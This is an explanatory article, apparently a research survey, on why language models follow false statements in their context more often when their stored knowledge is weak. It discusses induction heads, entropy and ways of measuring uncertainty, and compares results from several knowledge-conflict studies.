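# Why language models copy from their context when they are uncertain

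## What copying under uncertainty is and how a transformer can do it

A language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a factual question from its parametric knowledge or from its context. *Parametric knowledge* is the information that training stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and that the model can retrieve without help. The *context* is all the text the model has when it produces the next word, including instructions, documents, the question and anything the model has already written. *Recall* means answering from parametric knowledge, and *copying* means giving an answer because it appears in the context, whether or not it is correct. Many models copy more often when their parametric knowledge is weak, and this tendency is called copying under uncertainty.

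Take two prompts, each with a false statement in front of the question:

- The director of *The Dark Knight* is David Nutter. Who directed *The Dark Knight*?
- The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter. Who directed *Supercock*?

A model that copies under uncertainty ignores the false statement in the first prompt and answers Christopher Nolan. In the second, it copies the wrong name, David Nutter, instead of answering Gus Trikonis. Each prompt creates a *knowledge conflict*, which occurs when the context gives one answer and the model's parametric knowledge gives another, even if the stored answer is wrong. A model's *context-following rate* is the share of these conflicts in which it gives the context's answer.

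Real models behave less neatly than this pair suggests. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions of this kind, divided into thirds by the Wikipedia traffic of their subjects. When the prompt contained only the false statement and the question, four of the five models followed the statement at least 94% of the time, even for the most famous third. A difference between famous and obscure subjects appeared when a model had already answered the question and was then given a source that contradicted it. GPT-5.5 then gave the context's answer for 95% of the obscure third and 71% of the famous third, and Llama 4 Maverick for 85% and 54%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 95% on both. So the tendency to copy more when uncertain is a difference in rates, and a strong general tendency to follow the context can hide it. Page views are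 also only a proxy for what a model has stored.

### Logits, probabilities and entropy

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produce one token at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_t$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is higher than another's by $d$ is $e^d$ times as probable.

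In an illustration by Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, a small model has to complete "Vänern is the largest lake in". It gives Sweden (the right answer) a probability of 0.4, Norway 0.4 and Europe 0.2. Logits of 2.0, 2.0 and 1.3 would produce roughly those numbers. *Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are:

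$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy here is 1.52 bits. It would be 0.57 bits if one country had a probability of 0.9 and the other two had 0.05 each, and zero if a single token had all the probability.

The same 1.52 bits can come from different situations. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right ending (though "Scandinavia" would also be true), so a model that divides its probability between Sweden and Norway is missing a fact. Ahdritz and colleagues call this *epistemic uncertainty*, which more training or more information would remove. Their contrasting prompt is "Vänern is", where the next token could be "a", "the" or "located". Even a model with complete knowledge of Swedish lakes would spread its probability over these options, which is *aleatoric uncertainty*. If the three tokens had probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the entropy would again be 1.52 bits,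 so entropy alone can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

This difference matters a lot for copying. If the context contains the sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", a reader who is unsure which country the lake is in has a reason to say Sweden. But an earlier sentence that begins "Vänern is a" gives the reader hardly any reason to avoid "the" the next time "Vänern is" appears. Ahdritz and colleagues expected language models to behave like this reader, repeating the context more when their uncertainty is epistemic, and based a test on that expectation.

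### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network made of stacked layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later work on their inner mechanisms relies on. Each position in the text has a vector (a list of numbers) called the *residual stream*, which starts as a code for the token at that position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, and what it adds stays unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits for the next token.

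Because the stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the total. Researchers studying copying can therefore work out how much a single component added to each of the logits for "Warsaw" and "London" after "The capital of Poland is London".

Two kinds of component do the adding. *Attention heads* move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$ the vector

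$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. To get them, the head computes a "query" vector at position $i$ and a "key" vector at every position $j$, and gives most weight to the positions whose keys match the query. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head carries over from those positions. Where a head reads and what it carries are therefore separate properties. In a head that copies, the carried information raises the logit of the very token at the position it reads from.

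*Feed-forward layers* work on one position at a time. Each consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the residual stream with a stored pattern and adds more of a stored output vector the better they match. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) summarises research that treats these layers as a key-value memory for facts, with the pattern as the key and the output vector as the value.

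Recall appears to need both feed-forward layers and attention heads. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) summarizes earlier findings that facts are stored mainly in the feed-forward layers and that attention heads extract them from the position of the subject. In rough terms, for "The capital of Poland is", feed-forward layers add information about Poland at the token "Poland", and an attention head in a later layer carries the capital from there to the last token, where it raises the logit of "Warsaw". Attention heads therefore take part in both recall and copying, and both processes add to the same logits.

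### How an induction head completes a repeated name

The best-understood copying mechanism is the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues first described and named it in two-layer toy transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then gave it a testable definition and extended the idea to large models. Work on copying usually starts from this paper.

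One early example was the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, which repeats the name Dursley. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once when the text reaches "Mrs D".

1. At the first mention, an attention head in an early layer had copied information one position forward. The residual stream at "urs" therefore contains a record that the preceding token was "D".
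2. At the new "D", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, computes a query that matches keys with the record "preceded by D". The key at the old "urs" fits, and most of the attention goes there.
3. The head carries the identity of "urs" to the current position and raises its logit.
4. The model outputs "urs". At the next step the same procedure, starting from "urs", finds "ley".

This kind of copying takes two attention heads in different layers, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers and none in models with one. If the current token has not occurred earlier in the text, the induction head attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing.

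The procedure uses no stored facts about the Dursleys. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by how it behaves on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token ("prefix matching"), and its output must raise that token's logit ("copying"). Knowledge stored in the model's parameters doesn't help predict random tokens, so the head's correct predictions come from the context.

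How directly this applies to false statements depends on the prompt. Tighidet and colleagues use conflicts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where the wording repeats exactly, so a literal induction head is enough to produce "Italy". The *Supercock* prompt is harder because its question rephrases the statement, so the token just before the answer may not match anything that came before "David Nutter". Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar heads handle such cases by matching text that is similar rather than identical, though their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, later identified separate heads that copy whole words or names by meaning, alongside those that copy token by token.

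### Passive competition and active control

An induction head matches tokens, and the procedure above does not depend on how uncertain the model is about the answer. Yet models copy more when they are more uncertain. This could happen in two broad ways.

Write $r$ for the lead, in logits, that recall gives the stored answer over the context's answer, and $c$ for the amount that copying adds to the context's answer. If those two answers are the only ones in the running, the context's answer has probability

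$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r - c}}$$

and comes out ahead whenever $c$ is larger than $r$.

*Passive competition* is the hypothesis that models copy under uncertainty only because the recall signal is weak. The copying term $c$ stays about the same from fact to fact, while $r$ varies. If $c$ is 3 and $r$ is 1 for *Supercock*, the context's answer gets a probability of 88%. If $r$ is 6 for *The Dark Knight*, it gets 5%, even though the copying heads do the same thing in both cases. At the extreme, there is no recall signal. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found that GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test set without help, so a false author's name in the prompt had no recalled answer to compete with.

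*Active control* is the hypothesis that an internal signal of uncertainty or reliability strengthens or weakens copying. On this account, $c$ varies, and might be 1 for *The Dark Knight* and 5 for *Supercock*. The signal could strengthen copying when knowledge is missing or hold it back when knowledge is present. Tighidet and colleagues identify a handful of "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward layer that may hold copying back. These neurons change how spread out the probabilities are but mostly preserve the ranking of tokens. When the neurons were switched off, a small share of answers changed to the context's answer.

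Both hypotheses predict that context overrides a model's knowledge of obscure facts more often, so we cannot distinguish them just by measuring how often the model follows its context. Changes in probability can also be misleading, because the same increase in a token's logit can make copying appear to switch on in one case and stay off in another. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 5% raises the probability to 51%, while adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.1% raises it to only 2%.

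Passive competition and active control predict different activity inside the model. Under passive competition, the copying heads should add about as much to "David Nutter" in the *Dark Knight* prompt as in the *Supercock* prompt. Under active control, they should add more in the *Supercock* prompt, or some later component should cancel less of what they add. An experimenter could also test the hypotheses by weakening recall of Nolan's name while leaving any uncertainty signal unchanged. Under passive competition, the model should then copy as readily as it does for an obscure film with equally weak recall. Under active control, it should copy less readily, because the signal is still set for a well-known fact. However, the model might compute its uncertainty signal from the strength of recall, so the experimenter would have to weaken recall after the point where the model computes the signal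 to avoid changing both.

The two Vänern prompts offer a further comparison. Give a token the same starting probability in both, and let it appear earlier in the context. A fixed copying term raises it equally in both. A signal specific to epistemic uncertainty would raise it more after "the largest lake in". (A model might also have learned which forms of sentence take a single answer, with no estimate of its own ignorance, and that would produce the same result.)

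Changing how much a model copies by pushing its activations along some direction does not establish active control, because the model may never use that direction for that purpose. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, could push small models from recall to copying, and with more difficulty back again, by adding multiples of one vector to their activations. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, raise this objection and propose a stricter test, which is to swap the values that occur naturally along the direction between two matched prompts and see whether the choice of source switches too. Applied to uncertainty, active control predicts that moving the natural value from the *Supercock* prompt into the *Dark Knight* prompt makes the model copy more, while recall of Nolan stays as strong as before. Both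 hypotheses could hold, with weak recall and a larger copying term, and then the question is how much each contributes.

### Why copying is not in itself a fault

Someone who has never heard of the film *Supercock*, but has a page in front of them that names a director, will give that name when a friend asks who directed it. This is reasonable, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a reader favours one of two answers with log-odds $r$, then reads a statement supporting the other from a source that is right 95% of the time. The reader should subtract $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, about 2.9, from $r$. This is the same calculation as in passive competition with a copying term of 3. If the source really is that reliable, the reader should switch answers only when $r$ is less than about 2.9.

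A model should often follow its context even when it is confident of a different answer. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model whose training ended before that final can only get the answer right by taking it from the prompt. They contrast this with prompt injection, in which someone plants false text for the model to use. The model may also interpret the prompt as a request to copy. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, GPT-5.5 gave the document's false answer every time when told to rely only on the document, and in 6% of cases when told to use its own knowledge.

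A fixed copying term is a problem because it treats every text as equally reliable, whoever wrote it. Models do adjust somewhat to how certain a text sounds. Qwen2.5-7B gave the false colour 90% of the time when Shih and colleagues told it that grass is "definitely purple", but only 14% of the time when they described this as an "unverified rumor". However, the model was responding to wording, and anyone who plants a false statement can choose to word it confidently.

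## Measuring whether a model copies more when it knows less

To find out whether a model copies more when its knowledge is weak, researchers ask it the same question with and without a false answer in the prompt. The usual procedure is:

1. Ask the question on its own ("closed-book") and record the answer.
2. Estimate how well the model knows the fact, for example from the probability it gives that answer.
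3. Put a different answer of the same kind into the prompt, such as another director's name for a question about a director.
4. Ask again, and record whether the model gives the inserted answer, its own earlier answer or something else.
5. Do this for hundreds of questions and plot the context-following rate against the estimate from step 2.

If the model copies more under uncertainty, the curve falls as knowledge rises.

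Asking a question closed-book, with no context supplied, identifies facts for which a model has no answer of its own, such as the book authors that GPT-2 could not name. When Fouilhé and colleagues ran this check on 31 models, those with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name 85% or more of the world capitals and official languages in the test, so a false capital in the prompt did compete with a stored one. An experiment that keeps questions with no stored answer will tend to show a steeper curve, because the model knows least about those questions and has nothing stored to compete with the inserted answer.

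Scoring also affects the result. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced a *memorization ratio*, which measures how often a model sticks to its answer:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it switches to the substitute. The memorization ratio excludes replies that match neither. A model that keeps its answer 20% of the time, switches 40% of the time and gives another answer 40% of the time has a memorization ratio of 33% and a context-following rate of 40%. The two measures need not add up to 100%, so results from papers that use different ones can look further apart than they are.

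Whether a model copies can depend more on the prompt's wording than on the fact. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced "Q: What is the capital of…" with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of…", the share of recalled answers from Qwen3-14B changed by 95 percentage points. They also inserted about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between the false statement and the question, which raised the context-following rate of Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93% but lowered the rate of some Qwen3 and Ministral models by 28 to 39 points. A single rate is therefore a poor measure of a model's tendency to copy. Testing whether a model copies more when it is uncertain requires comparing well-known and poorly known facts in the same prompt.

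### How believable the false passage is

Two early papers reached opposite conclusions about whether models follow a false passage at all. Longpre and colleagues took questions paired with passages containing the answer and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

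Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on Natural Questions, a large set of questions that people had typed into Google. The model's memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on test questions whose answers never appeared in that set. They presented their results as a warning about over-reliance on memory, but this contrast is also an early sign of copying under uncertainty, since the model followed the passage far more when it had not learned the answer during fine-tuning. It is not a clean test, because they selected questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage in view, and that doesn't show it could answer them without the passage.

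In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models followed false evidence much more often. They had each of eight models answer a question and write a passage supporting its answer. They discarded the question if the model answered that it did not know, or if it changed its answer when given its own passage. ChatGPT then wrote a passage from scratch supporting a different answer. Many of the questions came from PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, each listed with its subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. When the only evidence was two false passages, the memorization ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7% for Vicuna-7B to 15.8% for PaLM2, with GPT-4 at 8.9%.

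Xie and colleagues also tried name replacement on the same models and found that the models often kept their own answers, probably because the edited text still contained clues to the original answer. One edited sentence called London the capital of the USA but went on to mention the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. A passage written from scratch has no such clues. Similarly, when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19.

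The coherence of the passage therefore explains a good part of the disagreement. It may not explain all of it, because T5 had been fine-tuned on many of the test questions, while Xie and colleagues used general-purpose models.

Coherent passages make an effect of knowledge hard to detect, because a model that accepts nearly every false passage has a flat curve whatever it knows. Xie and colleagues saw a clear effect of popularity when the prompt contained both the false passage and the model's own passage supporting its answer. GPT-4 then kept its answer more than 60% of the time overall and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects.

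### Four estimates of what a model knows

*Popularity* is the simplest estimate. Researchers look up page views, or how common a name is in ordinary text, and assume that models have learned more about famous subjects. The estimate is the same for every model, and it describes the subject rather than the fact, so it can mislead when, for example, a famous film has an obscure screenwriter. Fouilhé and colleagues used word frequency for country names and found the expected pattern in 17 of 31 models, but no relation in Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested. They suggest that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens may have stored even the rare countries firmly, leaving no weak knowledge to detect, or that word frequency may be a poor guide to what was in its training data.

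*Closed-book token probability* is the average (log) probability of the tokens in the answer a model gives without context. But a model can give a high probability to a guess. In *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), Llama-3's answers about news events had an average probability of 0.61 and 7% of them were right, while GPT-4o's answers about Olympic records averaged 0.50 and 63% were right. A wrong answer isn't necessarily a guess, since a model can store a falsehood and hold to it. But some guesses are easy to predict from their format. Once a model has started to write a year or a round number, the remaining tokens may have high probabilities even if the model has stored no fact about the answer.

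*Entropy* depends on the probabilities of the alternatives as well as that of the chosen answer. Entropy over single tokens rises even when the model is unsure only about phrasing. *Semantic entropy* is meant to fix this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing before measuring the spread. Neither measure shows whether the model lacks a fact or the question has several good answers.

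*Agreement* measures whether the model repeats itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, asked each question in seven paraphrases, grouped the answers by meaning, and computed

$$S = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{7}\,\ln\frac{N_i}{7}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of answers in group $i$. If all seven agree, $S$ is 0. With one dissenting answer it is −0.41, and with seven different answers −1.95. They defined strong memory as a score of at least −0.25, so a question qualified only if the model gave the same answer all seven times. This catches guesses that change with the phrasing. It misses guesses that don't, such as a model that names the same well-known director for every film it can't place.

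### The effect of having already answered

Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes* experiment, introduced above, used popularity as its estimate and varied the design of the prompt. Its questions came from PopQA. The subjects of the most obscure 150 had 27 to 373 Wikipedia views a month, and those of the most famous 150 had between 2,893 and about 492,000. The false answer was another entity with the same role in Wikidata, put in a flat statement like the one about *Supercock*. After the closed-book question, each model faced the conflict in three designs:

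- **Statement only.** The false statement came directly before the question.
- **Reminder.** One message told the model what it had said closed-book, then gave the false statement and the question.
- **Earlier turn.** The question and the model's own answer stood in the conversation as a completed exchange. A new message then announced that a source disagreed, gave the false statement and repeated the question.

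The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer, first for the most obscure third of subjects and then for the most famous third.

| Model | Statement only | Reminder | Earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 98.7% | 98.0% → 91.3% | 95.3% → 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.7% → 98.0% | 96.0% → 94.5% |
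| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 83.3% → 78.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 82.0% → 52.7% | 84.6% → 53.8% |

(The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous subjects in the earlier-turn design. Its results show that this is the rate for obscure ones.)

Knowledge may have made a difference inside the models despite the near-constant copying with the statement only. Jeripity Venkata ran them at temperature 0, where a model outputs its highest-scoring token, so a copying term $c$ of 8 would give a context-following rate of 100% whether the lead of recall $r$ was 1 or 6.

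In the earlier-turn design, models clearly copied less when the subject was more famous. In a regression, the odds of copying fell by 31% to 40%, depending on the model, for each unit of log page views, or roughly each 2.7-fold increase in views. For Claude, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Llama, the effect held under several ways of handling replies that gave neither answer. This check was necessary for DeepSeek because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer, so its low copying rate does not mean that it stood by what it had said whenever it did not copy. Gemini's gradient was only 1.5 points and did not hold under all the checks.

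It is less clear why an earlier answer makes such a difference. The simplest explanation is that it adds support for the stored answer, which brings some famous facts above the threshold. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) report such an effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and so were less likely to change it, although they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. The position of the earlier answer seems to matter too. The reminder and earlier-turn designs gave GPT-5.5 the same two answers, yet for famous subjects it copied 98.7% of the time in the reminder design and 71.0% in the earlier-turn design. Jeripity Venkata suggests that some models treat the reminder as another claim by the user.

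The earlier-turn design also has a serious drawback for distinguishing copying from recall, because it puts the stored answer in the context as well. A model that outputs "Christopher Nolan" again may be recalling the name or copying it from its own previous turn. That alone can't produce the gradient, since obscure subjects had an earlier answer too, but the earlier answers may have differed in tone. If the model's earlier answer was "I'm not certain, but possibly Gus Trikonis" for the obscure film and just "Christopher Nolan" for the famous one, the hedge could have made the model more likely to abandon the obscure answer, without drawing on stored knowledge again. The experiment did not test for this. The two-passage prompts of Xie and colleagues have the same drawback, because they also put the model's own answer in the context.

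Page views were a rough proxy for what the five models knew. Closed-book, the models answered between 40% (DeepSeek) and 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly. For a more direct comparison, Jeripity Venkata split the replies in the reminder design by whether the model's closed-book answer had been right. Llama adopted the false answer on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference, but three of them (Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini) copied more than 90% of the time in that design, which left little room for a difference to appear.

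### Telling the model which source to use

The instructions in the prompt changed the results more than fame did. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) proposed that the task determines which source a model should use. To test this idea, Jeripity Venkata put 100 of the questions to the same five models with the false statement presented as a document. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they gave the false answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the reported copying rates fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek.

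These rates match the paper's breakdown by fame only if they leave out replies that gave neither the false answer nor the stored one. Over all 100 questions, the rates work out to 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude, 6% for Gemini, 41% for Llama and 63% for DeepSeek. By the same calculation, about half of Gemini's replies gave neither answer, so resisting the document did not always mean recalling the fact. Still, the result shows that Gemini's flat curve in the earlier experiment reflects a tendency to defer to the prompt, and that Gemini can also resist it.

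When told to use their own knowledge, the models again copied less for famous subjects. DeepSeek's rate fell from 76.5% for the most obscure third to 39.4% for the most famous, and Llama's fell from 55.9% to 27.3%. Claude's fell from 11.8% to zero, but that is a difference of four questions, with about 33 in each third.

Wu and colleagues found that wording had a similar effect on GPT-4. They instructed it either to answer only from the document (the strict prompt) or to use its judgement (the loose prompt). With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often overall, and the rate fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose.

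Both prompts that favoured the model's own knowledge named the source to use and implied that the document might be unreliable, so it is hard to say which of these reduced copying. Either way, the amount of copying changes with the prompt. This is consistent with passive competition, which only requires the copying term to stay about the same from fact to fact within one kind of prompt. But it also shows that models have some means of reducing copying, and active control would require uncertainty to act through a similar mechanism.

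### Estimating uncertainty from the model itself

*ClashEval* used the model's token probabilities instead of popularity. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They altered the answer in the document by small or large amounts and recorded how often each model gave the altered value. For GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, whose token probabilities were available, they sorted the questions into ten bins by the probability of the answer the model gave without the document.

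In all six subject areas, the models followed the document less as their closed-book probability rose. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, a probability 10 percentage points higher corresponded to a context-following rate 4.5 points lower. The relation was weak for news, perhaps because the models had never seen the events. Their token probabilities would then mostly reflect how predictable a certain kind of number is. Confidence did not reliably prevent copying. When the document was wrong and the model had the right answer closed-book, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

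*ClashEval* also shows that the falsehoods have to be about equally plausible across questions. The true maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20. It accepted 45 from an altered document, but when the document gave 300, it went back to 20. If an experiment paired its well-known facts with less plausible falsehoods, it would find a gradient that had nothing to do with knowledge. Jeripity Venkata found a few implausible falsehoods, including one that named an Assyrian king who died in the eighteenth century BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Some of the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the bare statement had implausible answers of this kind. Without those 60 questions, the gradient in the earlier-turn design shrank but remained significant.

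Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion by measuring memory strength as the agreement between a model's answers to paraphrases of a question. They gave six models a single false sentence and a choice between the model's own answer, the false one and "uncertain". Every model kept its own answer more often when its memory was stronger, both on PopQA and on Natural Questions, whose subjects are better known. GPT-4 kept its answer on 50% of Natural Questions and 13% of PopQA. Claude 3.5 kept its own answer on only 2% of Natural Questions, but it chose "uncertain" on 42%, most often when its memory was strong. Counting only kept answers would therefore make it seem to accept the false answer almost every time.

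The relation held within each model but not across models. Llama-3.2-3B had the weakest memory of the six but kept its own answer more often than every model except GPT-4. How much a model defers overall is therefore separate from how much its deference depends on knowledge. The amount of false text also mattered. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the false sentence twice instead of once, the share of Natural Questions on which it kept its answer fell from 50% to 20%. With the sentence and two paraphrases of the claim, the share was 11%.

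Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured the effect of context without asking whether the model switched answers. Their *persuasion score* is the divergence between the model's probabilities for answers $a$ to a question $q$ with and without a context $c$:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

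The score for a context is zero if the context doesn't change the model's answer probabilities. Averaging this score over many contexts gives the *susceptibility score* of the subject of the question. The paper's example is a sentence in which Harry hugs Voldemort, followed by a question about how friendly the two are. A model that has read about Harry Potter should change its answer less than it would if the sentence and question were about Susie and Alia, two people it has never encountered.

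One experiment used 122 kinds of question, such as the official language of a country, and compared 50 real subjects with 50 that GPT-4 had invented. A model can't have stored facts about an invented country, so this contrast in knowledge is about as sharp as possible. In the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real subjects were significantly less susceptible to context for 73 of the 122 kinds when the question was open, and for 61 when it asked for yes or no. The smallest Pythia model showed no difference, perhaps because it knew little about the real subjects either. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and the answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the correlation was modest (−0.23).

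However, susceptibility is tied to uncertainty by definition. It is the average amount by which contexts reduce the entropy of the answer, so it can't exceed the entropy the model started with, which is low when the model is nearly certain. Low susceptibility for familiar subjects is therefore partly a restatement of the model's greater certainty about them, and is weaker evidence about copying than a count of switched answers would be.

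### A study that found almost no relation

The main contrary evidence comes from *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which asked three models of about 7 billion parameters questions about facts that never change, facts that change over time, and matters that Wikipedia editors dispute. For each question, the study measured the model's semantic entropy without context, and then how much adding a passage changed its answers. The correlation between the two was 0.003, effectively zero.

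That figure is for Llama-2 on the roughly 2,500 facts that change over time. For Mistral and Qwen2 the relation was sometimes stronger, but its direction differed between models. The finding still challenges the idea that uncertain models copy more, though it could fit with the other results in several ways.

One is that Marjanović and colleagues did not measure copying. They used a *coherent persuasion score*, which, like the score of Du and colleagues, measures the distance between the model's answers before and after it sees the context. A model that is confident in a different answer has further to move. Suppose two models end up giving the context's answer a probability of 95%, but one began at 5% and the other at 50%. If the divergence is taken from the earlier probabilities to the later ones, as in this study, the confident model scores 2.65 and the unsure one 0.83. If uncertain models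 are easier to persuade but have less distance to cover, the two effects can cancel out.

The paper's own results on popularity suggest that this matters, because distance moved and answers switched had opposite relationships with popularity in the same data. Llama-2's persuasion score, which measures distance moved, was slightly higher for popular subjects (a correlation of 0.10). But when Marjanović and colleagues compared the questions on which each model adopted the context's answer with those on which it repeated its own, popularity was associated with slightly less switching in all three models.

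This can't be the whole explanation, because entropy predicted switching poorly too. When entropy was one standard deviation higher, Llama-2's chance of switching was practically unchanged, Mistral's was about 2 percentage points lower, and Qwen2's was 3 points higher.

A lack of well-known facts probably contributed. The three models answered only 7% to 13% of the questions correctly closed-book, so the study mostly compared unknown facts with each other. There was also little resistance to the context to explain. Marjanović and colleagues drew the questions about stable and changing facts from PopQA. Li and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B kept its own answer only 0.4% of the time on PopQA, against 7% on Natural Questions. Li and colleagues used shorter evidence and a multiple-choice format, so the rates are not directly comparable, but this model seldom kept its own answer on PopQA questions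 in either study.

The entropy measure may also be at fault. Ten sampled answers can form at most ten groups, which limits the entropy across groups to 2.3, yet the average scores in *DYNAMICQA* were between 10 and 19. The scores are this high because the formula averages the negative log probability of the sampled answers, and any particular string of up to 20 tokens is improbable. A model that answers in long or unusual phrases therefore scores as more uncertain than one that answers in a word, even if both answers state the same fact.

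Marjanović and colleagues emphasise a different explanation. Facts that change leave several answers in the training data, and these facts were harder to override with context. Llama-2 repeated its own answer on 9.4% of changing facts and 6.2% of stable ones, and the number of edits to a fact in Wikidata predicted resistance better than popularity did. Having several stored answers could make a model uncertain but less likely to copy from the context, while not knowing the answer makes it uncertain and more likely to copy. A single entropy score would not separate these two kinds of uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, but the scores barely tracked either edits or popularity, which looks more like a noisy measure than two effects cancelling out.

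When Jeripity Venkata tested edit counts on the 450 PopQA questions, the counts had no predictive value once page views were in the model. This is a weak test of the idea because most of those facts, such as who directed a film, do not change, and the counts covered all edits to a subject's entry rather than edits to the fact in question. Running the seven-paraphrase test on the *DYNAMICQA* questions would be more informative, since it would show whether the lack of a relation is due to the PopQA facts or to the entropy score.

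## Telling missing knowledge from questions with many right answers

A model's entropy can be high because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because a question has several right answers (aleatoric uncertainty), so a model that copies more when its entropy is high isn't necessarily copying out of ignorance. For example, a model that knows the history of the English Civil War well may divide its probability between Royalists and Parliamentarians when asked to name one of the two main factions. If the prompt mentions the Royalists, the model may copy that answer even though it knows both. To test whether ignorance leads to copying, researchers have to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

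### Why answer probabilities are not enough

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, show why entropy can't do this. They compare a model's probabilities $p$ for distinct answers with the true distribution $p^*$. For a question about which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes, $p^*$ puts everything on insulin. For a question about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, it is spread over metformin, sulfonylureas and others. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

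$$-\sum_a p^*(a)\ln p(a) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_a p^*(a)\ln p^*(a)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a p^*(a)\ln\frac{p^*(a)}{p(a)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If a question has one right answer, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then always means missing knowledge, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much of it on the right answer.

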